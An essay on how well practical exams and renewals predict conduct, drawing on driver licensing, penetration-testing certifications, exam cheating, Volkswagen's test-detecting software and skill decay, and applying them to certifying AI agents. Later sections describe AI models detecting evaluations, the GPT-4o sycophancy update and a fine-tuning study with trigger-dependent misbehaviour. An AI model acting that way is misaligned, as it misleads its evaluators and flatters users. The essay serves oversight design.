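New drivers are most likely to crash just after passing their test. In an American survey of 911 high school students, summarised by Helman and colleagues, the crash rate fell from 3.2 per 10,000 miles over the first 250 miles of driving to about 0.7 by 1,000 miles. Among 40,661 new drivers in Nova Scotia, the crash rate fell by a third between the first month and the sixth. Age also affects crash risk, but less than experience does.

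Supervised learners seldom crash. In Nova Scotia their crash rate was low from the start and did not change over two years of practice, so the danger begins when they start driving unsupervised. Helman and colleagues attribute this partly to how much supervised and unsupervised driving differ. A learner drives with a calm adult in the next seat, often on familiar roads. A month later the same person may be driving tired, at night, with noisy friends. People rarely transfer a skill well between such different situations, and the driving test resembles supervised driving because an examiner sits in the passenger seat.

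Over their first three years, new drivers in the British study also reported breaking traffic rules more often, for example by speeding or running red lights. Their crash risk still fell, because what they learned from experience outweighed their worse behaviour. An authority that looked only at crashes would mistake these drivers' growing skill for greater responsibility.

### Graduated driver licensing

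If the first unsupervised months are the most dangerous, an authority can limit what new licence holders do in that period. Graduated driver licensing is the best-studied example of staged permission, or allowing riskier work step by step. A learner first drives under supervision, usually for a minimum period or number of hours. In the intermediate stage, the driver may drive unsupervised, but not late at night or with several young passengers. These restrictions end after a set time or at a set age.

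There is strong evidence that graduated licensing reduces crashes among the youngest drivers. Helman and colleagues describe a 2004 review of 13 studies of 12 systems in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Nearly every study found fewer crashes. Stricter systems seem to work better. In *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, American states with laws rated "good" had 30 percent fewer fatal crashes per head among 15- to 17-year-olds than states with laws rated "poor". *Novice driver research findings*, a British government publication, calls the benefits of graduated licensing indisputable, but the evidence for education before driving "weak at best".

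It is less clear what happens when the restrictions end. *Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers* (2011) covers all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. According to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*, the programmes were associated with 26 percent fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12 percent more among 18-year-olds. The medical news site MDedge reports an estimated 1,348 fewer fatal crashes at age 16 and 1,086 more at 18 since the first programme in 1996. If both estimates are right, the net reduction across those two ages was only 262 fatal crashes.

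Nobody knows why the older teenagers did worse. Some may have waited until 18, when the American rules no longer apply, and started driving alone with little practice. Others may have gone through the stages but gained too little experience driving at night and with passengers.

Researchers have not found the same shift everywhere. Helman and colleagues cite work from North Carolina in which the benefits lasted after drivers got their full licences, and from Nova Scotia, where crash rates in the first year after the restrictions were about the same as before the scheme. A 2009 analysis of American and Canadian deaths found 19 percent fewer deaths at age 16 and no overall effect at 17, 18 or 19. Studies limited to drivers under 18 can't detect such a shift, because the extra crashes would come later.

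Most of the proven benefit of graduated licensing therefore comes from temporarily keeping new drivers out of dangerous situations. This is weaker support for the idea that people should earn riskier work through good conduct. One American study graded state systems on seven components, which were minimum ages, waiting periods, practice hours and restrictions on night driving and passengers, but did not include how well the driver had behaved. Britain has no full graduated system but does use conduct. *Driver2020* explains that new drivers who collect six penalty points within two years lose their licence and have to go through the learning process again. Penalty points are an incomplete record of bad driving, but drivers get them on ordinary journeys, when they are not trying to impress an examiner.

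### Knowing the limits and keeping to them

An exam can test whether candidates know the limits on their work and can keep to them, but it gives much weaker evidence about whether they will do so later. A learner who drives at 30 miles an hour through a 30 zone has shown that they can read the sign and control the car. The examiner learns little about how fast they will drive there next month when they are late for work.

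The Canadian communication score is the best evidence against making this distinction too sharp. Doctors knew examiners were marking them and had good reason to be polite, but some still talked down to the patient or ignored the patient's answers. Some may not have known how to do better, and others may have had habits too strong to hide. Either way, the communication score provided information about their later conduct that the rest of the practical test did not.

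Examiners learn more from a lapse than from good behaviour. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are careless at work. In the exam, 30 of those 100 do something careless, and so do 18 of the 900 careful candidates. Of the 48 who slip up, 30 (63 percent) are careless at work. The other 952 behave well, but 70 of them are also careless at work, so a good result only reduces the chance that a candidate is careless from 10 percent to about 7 percent. The reduction is even smaller if careless candidates can recognise what the examiner is looking for, as some AI models may be able to do.

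Failing those 48 candidates would remove nearly a third of the careless ones, which is a reason to score restraint. The remaining candidates would still need further checks before being trusted, because they would include more than two-thirds of the careless ones.

The OSCP hardly tests safe conduct, because it awards no marks for avoiding damage or staying within a scope. It also has the main features of a maximum performance situation, since a proctor is watching and a credential is at stake. It lasts nearly 24 hours, much longer than most laboratory tests of maximum performance, and tired candidates may well get careless. But motivation made no difference to maximum performance even over the five days of Klehe and Latham's study, so a long exam does not necessarily test everyday behaviour.

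Candidates must follow the rules about forbidden tools, but this shows only that they can obey instructions for a day while someone watches. To test respect for scope, OffSec could put a machine on the exam network that candidates have no permission to enter, and fail anyone who enters it. Candidates would soon hear about the trap and watch for it, but the exam would still identify anyone who didn't understand the limit or couldn't resist crossing it.

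To judge how a tester usually behaves, employers and customers need evidence other than exam results, such as the record of past work that Britain's CHECK scheme requires of team leaders.

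## How do preparation and cheating weaken a practical exam?

Preparation weakens a practical exam when it raises candidates' scores more than it raises their ability to do the job. Cheating does more damage, because candidates who already have the answers can pass with little ability. An examining body may not notice either problem for years, because a pass looks the same however the candidate got it.

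Candidates for a penetration testing exam can raise their scores in four ways, but only the first leaves the score as good a guide to how well they would do the job. They can learn the job by practising on many kinds of network until they can find weaknesses in one they have never seen. They can study the exam itself, including which flaws its designers favour and how the points add up. They can get the answers from someone who has already taken it. Or they can detect when an examiner is watching and take care only then.

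### A simple model of an exam score

Test-specific preparation is practice that raises the exam score without raising ability at the job by as much. A simple model shows how it affects the exam:

score = skill + test-specific preparation + error

Error here means luck, such as a bad night's sleep or a lenient examiner. Suppose that the three parts are independent of each other. Their variances measure how much candidates differ in each one. If skill has a variance of 1, preparation a variance of P and error a variance of E, the correlation between score and skill is

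1/√(1 + P + E)

When E is 0.5 and candidates don't differ in preparation, the correlation is 0.82. It falls to 0.63 if they differ as much in preparation as in skill (P = 1). If half of the candidates pass, about 80% of those who pass are in the top half for skill in the first case, and about 72% in the second. The correlation found for work-sample tests is much lower, at 0.33, because it is with performance at work, which depends on much besides skill.

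If everyone prepares equally, all scores rise by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same but more people reach a fixed pass mark. Suppose half of the candidates would pass without preparation, and preparation raises every score by one standard deviation of skill. About 79 percent would then pass, even though nobody had become better at the job.

The problem would not show up in reliability figures. A candidate who has learned the exam's patterns benefits from them again on a retake, so differences in preparation make the results more consistent. In the example, reliability rises from 0.67 to 0.80 while the correlation with skill falls. Repeating the exam doesn't help much. Averaging four sittings would cut the error variance to a quarter but raise the correlation only from 0.63 to 0.69, and no number of sittings could raise it above 0.71.

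The model is misleading when preparation and skill are correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, because stronger candidates also prepare harder, the score's correlation with skill is 0.80, almost as high as with no preparation. If weaker candidates cram to compensate and the correlation is −0.5, the score's correlation with skill drops to 0.41. Practice may also build skill, in which case part of the gain should count as skill. And the model hardly applies to stolen answers or test detection, which replace the candidate's ordinary performance instead of adding a few points to it.

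### Pilots and familiar emergencies

Airline pilots have to show in regular simulator checks that they can handle emergencies. Regulations require standardised scenarios for these checks, so pilots can largely predict what will happen. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether pilots could also handle emergencies they couldn't predict.

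*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a study of 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The pilots faced three emergencies: a stall, in which the wings lose lift; a sudden change of wind near the ground; and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they did in training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar circumstances, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

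Geven's explanation is that predictable drills don't teach pilots to recognise an emergency in its many forms. But the pilots may have known what to do and been too surprised to do it promptly. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* notes that they responded more slowly after a surprise, and that surprise or startle could explain their worse performance. A later simulator study, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, found that pilots who were more startled processed information more slowly.

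The result is worrying for a licensing authority under either explanation, because real emergencies come without warning. All 18 pilots would have passed a check that used only the familiar versions, and the authority would have learned little about how they would handle the unfamiliar ones.

### The case for preparation

Much of an exam's benefit can also come from candidates preparing for it, as it probably does with Britain's driving and hazard perception tests. An examining body that tried to stop candidates from preparing would lose this benefit.

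How much candidates learn depends on how they practise. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) had 20 airline pilots practise in a simulator of a light twin-engine propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot flew 14 short runs, about half an hour in all, in which an engine or the rudder failed. Ten pilots knew beforehand what would fail and flew the same few runs repeatedly. The other ten knew at first only that something would go wrong, and the researchers mixed their types of failure and varied the wind and when the failure came.

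All 20 then took off from a different airport. The right engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised coping with each failure but never landing with both. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Of the ten with predictable practice, two landed on the runway and four lost control in the air.

The two groups did not differ significantly in their response to a surprise unrelated to the practice or in a test of manual flying. The pilots with varied practice had therefore probably learned something about the failures themselves, and were not just calmer or better at handling the controls. The study was small, and because the final test came soon after the practice, it is unclear how long the advantage would last. Still, the same amount of practice produced very different results depending on how predictable it was.

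The practice labs that penetration testers use may work in a similar way. Breaking into fifty machines with different weaknesses probably makes someone better at investigating an unfamiliar one, while memorising the solutions to machines like those in the exam may mostly teach them which tool to try first. An examining body could measure the difference by testing candidates before and after lab practice on both an exam-style network and an unfamiliar one. If practice raised scores by 20 points on the exam-style network and 15 on the unfamiliar one, most of the gain would be skill, but if the gain on the unfamiliar network were only 3 points, most of the improvement would be specific to the exam.

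### The CREST exam leak

In August 2020, files about two exams run by CREST, a British non-profit, turned up on GitHub and Dropbox. The exams covered computer infrastructure and web applications. The files included documents from NCC Group, a Manchester security company that belongs to CREST. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* quotes a note in one file that offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time".

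CREST appointed an investigator with no previous connection to the security industry. *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) reports that the investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and identified 25 files of concern among about 400. Some were "brain dumps", notes of what candidates remembered after the exam. A panel of people from other CREST member companies considered his report. CREST concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. It held the company "vicariously responsible" as their employer and imposed new requirements on it, but did not expel it.

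NCC Group (2021) accepted CREST's requirements. It stressed that the inquiry had found no evidence that the company knew about or condoned the breaches, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021) also reports that CREST found no "anomalies" suggesting that candidates had benefited.

This is only weak reassurance, because candidates who had seen the tasks and candidates who had been taught very well would both tend to pass at the first attempt, and the results alone might not distinguish them. Vumetric's *CREST president Ian Glover to retire after 13 years* (2021), a repost of a Register story, reports that numerous former staff had also alleged a wider problem, a culture of showing marked copies to exam candidates. They spoke anonymously, and the inquiry did not find that the company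 had approved of this.

CREST told its members that it had retired the leaked elements between June 2018 and July 2020, according to Vumetric's *CREST we are investigating NCC Group certification cheat sheet scandal* (2020). If candidates wrote the notes between 2012 and 2014, some of the leaked tasks could have stayed in the exams for at least four more years.

The case shows that an employer can have a reason to weaken an exam, even though it also needs competent staff. Certificates help a consultancy win work, and every failed attempt takes time and money. Glover, then CREST's president, told Muncaster that no company wants an employee to cheat through an exam. That may be true of the company as a whole, but a manager who needs a certified tester for next month's contract is under pressure to get someone through quickly. The boundary between preparation and cheating was also unclear, since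 training material based on an exam can range from a fair exercise to a copy. CREST has since promised clearer guidance on training and now asks member companies to make declarations about their training material.

### The missile officers who wanted perfect scores

Officers on nuclear missile crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana shared answers to monthly proficiency tests, although they could probably have passed honestly. WFAE (2014) reports that these were written tests of procedures, so the case is better evidence about incentives than about the design of practical exams.

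The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) explains the incentive to cheat. Crew members took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions, and the pass mark was 90 percent. But commanders used the scores in promotion decisions, sometimes as the only thing separating one officer from another, so officers felt they had to score 100 percent every time.

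An honest officer was unlikely to meet that standard. An officer who knows the answers to 97 percent of the questions has about a 99 percent chance of passing any one test, but only about a 6 percent chance of three perfect scores in the same month. The commanders were ranking good officers by one or two mistakes, which depend heavily on luck, and four officers could prevent those mistakes by sending their colleagues the answers by phone.

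Investigators found signs of cheating from November 2011 to November 2013. They reviewed 88 cases and upheld 79, some of them against officers who had known about the cheating and not reported it. The Air Force had discovered it only by chance, when agents searched officers' phones in a drug investigation. In a survey reported in the Associated Press article *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, 60.2 percent of officers surveyed agreed to some extent that squadron leaders were aware of improper behaviour, but the investigation found no commander who knew of the specific forms of cheating at Malmstrom.

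Lowther, who served on the investigation team, writes in *A year later* (2015) that none of the officers who cheated at Malmstrom did so in order to pass. A retest of missile crews gives this some support, since 96 percent of the first 277 people passed (Garamone, *ICBM retesting continues, Hagel open to incentives for missileers*). However, the retest covered the whole missile force, so it doesn't show how the officers who cheated would have done without cheating. If Lowther is right, the passes at Malmstrom were still fair evidence of basic knowledge, but the perfect scores were weak evidence of which officers were best.

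### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test. It turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, a serious health concern, at up to 40 times the legal limit.

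The laboratory measured the exhaust correctly and would have got the same result if it had repeated the test, and nobody had stolen any answers. But the cars ran their engines differently on the road, so the result did not apply there. Volkswagen's engineers had to program the cars to behave differently during a test, whereas an AI agent might learn to do so in training.

Researchers uncovered the problem during a project meant to show European legislators that diesel cars could run cleanly. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, chose cars sold in the United States as examples. It gave a team at West Virginia University about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on set routes in California. They also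 drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways. Two of the cars were also tested in the state regulator's laboratory for comparison, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*.

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 on the road, and another by a factor of 5 to 20. These figures did not by themselves prove cheating, because hills, traffic and weather all affect a car's emissions. Dan Carder, one of the university researchers, says in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a difference of 3 to 4 times between road and laboratory would not have surprised the team. Driving conditions could not easily explain figures as high as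 Volkswagen's, and the federal and Californian regulators investigated further.

The timeline in Thiruvengadam (2019) dates the team's tests to March through May 2013 and its final report to May 2014. Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to the Californian regulator until September 2015 that they had used a "defeat device". By then the company had been selling cars with the device for about seven model years. It later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion in civil cases.

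### Countermeasures

Fresh tasks are the most direct remedy for rehearsed drills and leaked answers. CREST changed some of its exams after the leak, and the pilots' results suggest that unfamiliar versions of a task can expose weaknesses that the usual ones miss. But new tasks vary in difficulty, so luck affects scores more. In the simple model, fresh tasks are worthwhile if they reduce the variance due to preparation (P) by more than they increase the variance due to error (E). If they cut P from 1 to 0.2 but raised E from 0.5 to 0.8, the correlation between score and skill would rise from 0.63 to 0.71.

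Proctoring matters for an exam that people take at home, such as the OSCP, but it would have done little in the cases above. The CREST candidates wrote down, after the exam, what they remembered, and the missile officers could pass on answers before their colleagues took the test. Volkswagen's cheating took place in a laboratory, in front of the people testing its cars.

Checks should look like ordinary work, so that whoever is being tested cannot detect them. The road measurements are the best evidence for this, since they revealed in a few months what years of laboratory tests had missed. The EPA responded by adding screening for defeat devices to its own oversight programmes. Before a routine penetration test, a customer could plant a known weakness on its network, set up a machine outside the agreed scope, and see what the tester does. Even occasional checks can catch persistent carelessness.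 If a customer or employer checked 5 percent of jobs at random, and every check revealed any carelessness, a tester who was careless on every job would have a 64 percent chance of being caught within 20 jobs.

Lowering the stakes of each test reduces the reason to cheat. The Air Force began recording only pass or fail, and later replaced the monthly test with an extra simulator session in which crews could make mistakes without punishment. When Lowther returned after a year and interviewed more than 50 people, he found a marked change in the force. However, he gives no figures on cheating, and the new testing policy may not have caused the change, because the Air Force had also spent more on the missile crews and begun adding staff.

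Pass-or-fail marking suited the missile officers because nearly all of them could pass. It would do less to deter cheating in a licensing exam, where the candidates with the strongest reason to cheat are those who expect to fail. A licensing authority could base its decision on several sittings with different tasks, so that no single result settled it. A leaked task would then help candidates less, and luck would matter less, but candidates and examiners would have to pay for the extra sittings.

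## How long does a pass remain good evidence?

A pass can lose much of its value within months if the holder rarely uses the skills tested, while someone who uses them every week may keep them for years. An AI agent doesn't forget through disuse, but its behaviour can change as soon as someone updates it.

A certificate can become misleading because the holder has lost skill or the work has changed. It can also stop separating strong candidates from weak ones because nearly everyone now passes or prepares for the exam. An examining body could check which has happened by giving a sample of holders both the exam they originally passed and the current one. If many fail the old exam, they have probably lost skill. If they pass the old exam but fail the current one, the work has probably changed. If nearly everyone passes both, including people whose employers rate them poorly, the exam no longer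 does much to separate strong candidates from weak ones.

### Skills that fade without use

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill through lack of use. The best-known estimates come from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which expressed the loss in standard deviations. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reproduces their results and repeats the analysis on studies from the same period, but only for skills with a physical component. The table shows both sets of estimates, with the number of results behind each in brackets.

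| Time without use | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, accuracy in physical skills |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 0.02 (3) | included below |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
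| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

A loss of 1.27 standard deviations means that the average person scored lower than about 90 percent of people had scored straight after training. Arthur and colleagues' own summary puts the loss after a year at 1.4 standard deviations. In a passage that Bet On It's *Forgetting* quotes, they describe this as performing at less than 92 percent of the earlier level. That misreads the statistic and suggests a loss of about 8 percent, when the real loss is much worse. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations means that the average person had fallen below about 92 percent of the original group.

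The losses in the table don't grow steadily because each row combines different studies of different tasks. Very few studies tested people after more than six months, although these longer gaps matter most for a certificate. Newer research has filled some of this gap. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's work, combines 1,344 results and finds that accuracy falls by about 0.08 standard deviations a month. People who didn't use their skills lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a smaller meta-analysis of workplace training, found an average loss of only 0.38 and no clear straight-line relation with time.

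These averages apply only loosely to penetration testers. Their work is mostly mental, and Arthur and colleagues found that skill at mental tasks decayed more than skill at physical ones, by nearly half a standard deviation. But a working tester practises many of the skills every week. The skills most at risk are those a tester seldom needs, such as recognising that a familiar tool is giving false results.

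### Resuscitation after the course

People learn resuscitation for emergencies and may then not use it for years. *Nurses' ACLS, BLS Skills Erode Quickly, Study Confirms* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) describes a study of 133 nurses. Of those tested three months after training, 63 percent passed a basic life support test, compared with 58 percent of those tested after a year. For advanced life support, the figures were 30 and 14 percent. The nurses still remembered the theory, so a written test would not have revealed their loss of skill.

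Pass rates also depend on how strict the test is. *Three-Month Retention of Basic Life Support with an Automated External Defibrillator* retested members of the public three months after a course, and only about 11 percent passed. Yet the people retested performed, on average, more than 13 of the 17 skills adequately. Most of them would probably have been some use in an emergency, even though they failed the test.

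Some people keep their skills for longer. In *Preservation of Basic Life Support Competencies Among Certified First Responders*, Goričan, Šorgo and Strnad (2026) studied Slovenian volunteers, mostly firefighters, whose licences last one year. The 97 new volunteers they retested after a year had a median practical score of 53 out of 55, the same as after the course. The result may be too favourable, because the researchers originally tested 342 volunteers and those who returned may have been the keenest.

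Goričan and colleagues also tested volunteers with five to ten years of experience. Those who had attended no cardiac arrests since their last renewal had a median score of 49, compared with 52 for those who had attended at least one and 54 for newly certified volunteers. The experienced volunteers had all been due a refresher course every year, which suggests that annual renewal had not fully made up for a lack of real cases. But nobody had recorded their original scores, and the better volunteers may have answered more calls. Goričan and colleagues suggest that renewal should take into account how many real emergencies a volunteer has attended.

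More frequent practice seems to help. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies and found that people generally kept their skills better after several spaced sessions than after a single one, although many of the studies had weaknesses. A workplace that trains its first-aiders only when their certificates expire may be waiting too long. *First aid skill retention of first responders within the workplace* found that many skills had fallen to arguably unacceptable levels before the two-year renewal date, some within 30 days.

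### Flying without the computer

Skills can also fade in people who work every day, if a machine does part of the job for them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and removed their automation one piece at a time.

The pilots could still handle the aircraft, although only two of them practised at least sometimes with the autopilot and flight director both turned off. The flight director shows pilots what control movements to make. With both systems off on arrival, the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 with full automation, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

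The pilots had much more trouble with the mental tasks that the computer usually handled. Without the flight management computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant navigation error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. When the researchers made an altimeter give a false reading, all 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but 12 followed that altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude.

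Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing. The study can't confirm this, because it was small and did not measure how well the same pilots had navigated earlier in their careers.

Penetration testers may face a similar problem as they hand more of their work to AI. A tester could stay quick with the usual commands while getting worse at noticing when an agent has misread a network. A renewal exam that allowed AI throughout would not detect this loss, but one with a section where the AI gave wrong answers might.

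### Changing work and exams that everyone passes

A certificate holder may keep every skill the exam tested and still be out of date. OffSec added an Active Directory set to the OSCP exam in January 2022, so someone who passed in 2019 did not have to attack one. Their certificate is still evidence of general hacking ability, but it is not evidence that they can attack Microsoft networks, and refresher training in the old syllabus would not teach them to.

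A certificate can also become weaker evidence even if its holders remain just as competent. The American Board of Internal Medicine requires doctors to pass or take part in periodic assessments to stay certified. In 2025, 99 percent of the certificates due for assessment met the requirement. About 90 percent did so through a programme of quarterly questions, in which doctors get a pass-or-fail decision only after five years. Most specialties began the programme in 2022, so their doctors have only had to take part so far.

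Only 940 of 94,672 certificates failed to meet the requirement in 2025. In 820 of those cases, the doctor had not attempted the exam in the final year allowed. In the other 120, or about one certificate in 800, the doctor took it and failed. Some weak doctors may have stopped practising or let their certificates lapse earlier, and others may have studied hard enough to pass. Still, staying certified is weak evidence of how a doctor compares with others who have also stayed certified.

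The programme may do more good as training. ABIM's *In this edition of News and Notes…* (2026) cites a survey in which 95 percent of respondents reported learning something from the quarterly questions. The driving test seems to have the same benefit, which does not depend on many people failing.

### Does re-examining doctors improve care?

ABIM stopped issuing lifetime certificates in 1990, but doctors who already had one could keep it. This created a natural experiment, and two research teams published results in the same December 2014 issue of the medical journal JAMA.

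*Association Between Imposition of a Maintenance of Certification Requirement…* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2014) compared 956 internists who first certified in 1991 and had to recertify in 2001 with 974 who had certified in 1989 and were exempt. It examined how outcomes for the two groups' older patients changed between 1999–2000 and 2002–2005. Comparing the changes removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one having slightly sicker patients throughout.

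The main measure of quality was hospital stays that good outpatient care might have prevented. As the patients aged, these rose from 37.9 to 61.8 a year per 1,000 patients of doctors who had to recertify, and from 37.0 to 61.4 per 1,000 patients of exempt doctors. After adjustment, the increases differed by 0.1, with a plausible range of −1.7 to 1.9. Costs grew more slowly for patients of the doctors who had to recertify, by $167 per patient a year, or 2.5 percent of the average cost.

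Hayes, Jackson and colleagues (2014), in *Association Between Physician Time-Unlimited vs Time-Limited Internal Medicine Board Certification…*, compared 71 internists with time-limited certificates to 34 with lifetime certificates at four US veterans' hospitals. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten measures, such as cancer screening rates and blood pressure control. But with so few doctors, the study could have missed moderate differences. For example, the odds that diabetic patients had their blood pressure under control could have been anywhere from 31 percent lower to 40 percent higher in the time-limited group.

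Opponents of recertification from the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons, a rival certifying body, point out that ABIM employed Gray and several of his co-authors. They add that the exempt doctors in Gray's study were older and had scored lower on their first exam, and that the saving may be a chance result of testing many outcomes. One of them cites Hayes and colleagues as proof that recertification has no effect on the quality of care, but a study of 105 doctors is too small to show that. Other reviewers for the board praise the design of Gray's study but find the saving unimpressive.

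In MDedge's *Studies: MOC saves money, may not improve quality of care*, Gray defends the result by arguing that preparing for recertification could have led doctors to order fewer unnecessary tests, since some of the questions were about using scans and other tests appropriately. He also argues that even a fraction of the saving, spread over nearly 50 million patients, would exceed the cost of the programme. *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014) reports that the results neither support nor rule out an effect on quality.

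A later study funded by ABIM found small differences in care between internists who kept up their certification and those who let it lapse. I.M. Matters' *ABIM study finds MOC status associated with higher HEDIS process measures* (2018) reports on 1,260 internists who first certified in 1991. Among patients whose doctors kept up their certification, 72.0 percent had a mammogram every two years, compared with 67.8 percent of patients whose doctors let it lapse. The doctors chose whether to recertify, so those who did may have been more conscientious to begin with and better at arranging mammograms for that reason.

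Together, these studies suggest that a re-examination every ten years has at most a small effect on doctors who see patients every day. They are much weaker evidence about people who rarely use a skill, for whom the resuscitation results are a better guide. They also cover only written questions and study modules, so a practical re-examination might have a different effect.

### Renewal for pilots, reactor operators and OSCP holders

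American pilots have different renewal periods for different skills. As Casner and colleagues explain, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone by sight, but only six months to fly by instruments. Earlier research found that pilots kept their hand skills but lost many of their thinking skills after four months away, and flying by instruments depends more on thinking. Some rules depend on a change of aircraft instead of time, so a pilot who moves from one type of airliner to another normally needs a new type rating, however recent the last check was.

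The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines several approaches for nuclear reactor operators. Their licences last six years, but they must also pass a practical test every year and a written exam at least every two years. To stay active, they must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before working independently again. Unlike an expiry date, the shift rule deals directly with skills going unused.

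OffSec's approach is looser. Since November 2024, candidates who pass its exam have received both the permanent OSCP and the OSCP+, which expires after three years. Holders can renew the OSCP+ by passing a recertification exam, passing another qualifying OffSec exam or completing a continuing education programme. Passing the recertification exam shows that a holder still has the skill, but someone who takes courses may learn about new techniques without having to use them under exam conditions.

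### What changes in an AI agent

An agent stored for three years and then switched on with the same model, instructions and tools would be as capable as before, but its knowledge would be three years old and the networks it had to test would have changed. A human tester hears about new flaws from colleagues and the news, but a stored agent learns of them only if someone gives it the information or a way to look it up.

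Agents seldom stay the same for three years. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more flattering and more willing to endorse users' bad decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the update had done well in the usual evaluations and in trials with users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. A retest can miss a change if it checks only for problems the developer already expected.

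Extra training on one task can also change how an agent behaves on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On a set of unrelated questions, the new model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which is reassuring for a penetration testing company that wants to train an agent on attack code. But in another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when the question contained a particular trigger, so a retest without the trigger would have found almost no misbehavior.

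New tools can make an agent more capable even if the model stays the same. *SWE-agent* (2024), by Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 300 real software problems. The model solved 11 percent using an ordinary command line and 18 percent using commands designed for it. The gain may be different for current models, which are far more capable. But an authority that had tested GPT-4 only with the ordinary command line would have underestimated what the agent could do with the new commands, and therefore what damage it could cause.

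An agent with a memory can change without an update. If it saves notes after each job, a mistaken note such as "this customer allows tests of supplier systems" could affect every later job. The agent would then be working in a different configuration from the one that passed the exam.

### Renewal by calendar and by change

Renewal by calendar requires a new exam after a fixed period. This suits people, whose skills decay gradually enough that a six-month-old result is usually only somewhat out of date. It also regularly lets the examining body add new kinds of work to the exam. But if a developer updated an agent every two weeks, a three-year cycle like that of the OSCP+ would allow 78 updates between exams.

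Renewal by change requires a new exam whenever the agent's configuration changes. It would catch a new model or new permissions before they reached a customer. It would not retest an unchanged agent when the networks it works on change, so an authority would also need an expiry date.

One objection to requiring an exam after every update is that agents would always be waiting for one, because developers update their products so often. This would be expensive, and it could make customers less safe if an operator delayed an urgent fix to avoid losing its licence.

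Automated retests would remove much of the cost. An examining body could run many copies of an agent on separate simulated networks overnight, which it can't do with a person. But frequent retests, like unlimited retakes of the driving test, give unsafe candidates more chances to pass by luck. If an unsafe version had a 10 percent chance of passing, a developer who submitted 20 such versions would have an 88 percent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results were independent. The examining body would therefore have to count failed attempts, and use fresh tasks so that developers couldn't gradually fit the agent to the test.

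An operator could also freeze the certified version and release updates only a few times a year. This would work best if the operator controlled the model. Many operators rent one from another company, which may eventually withdraw the certified version. Urgent fixes would need an exception, such as installing the fix at once but having a person approve every action until the agent passed a retest.

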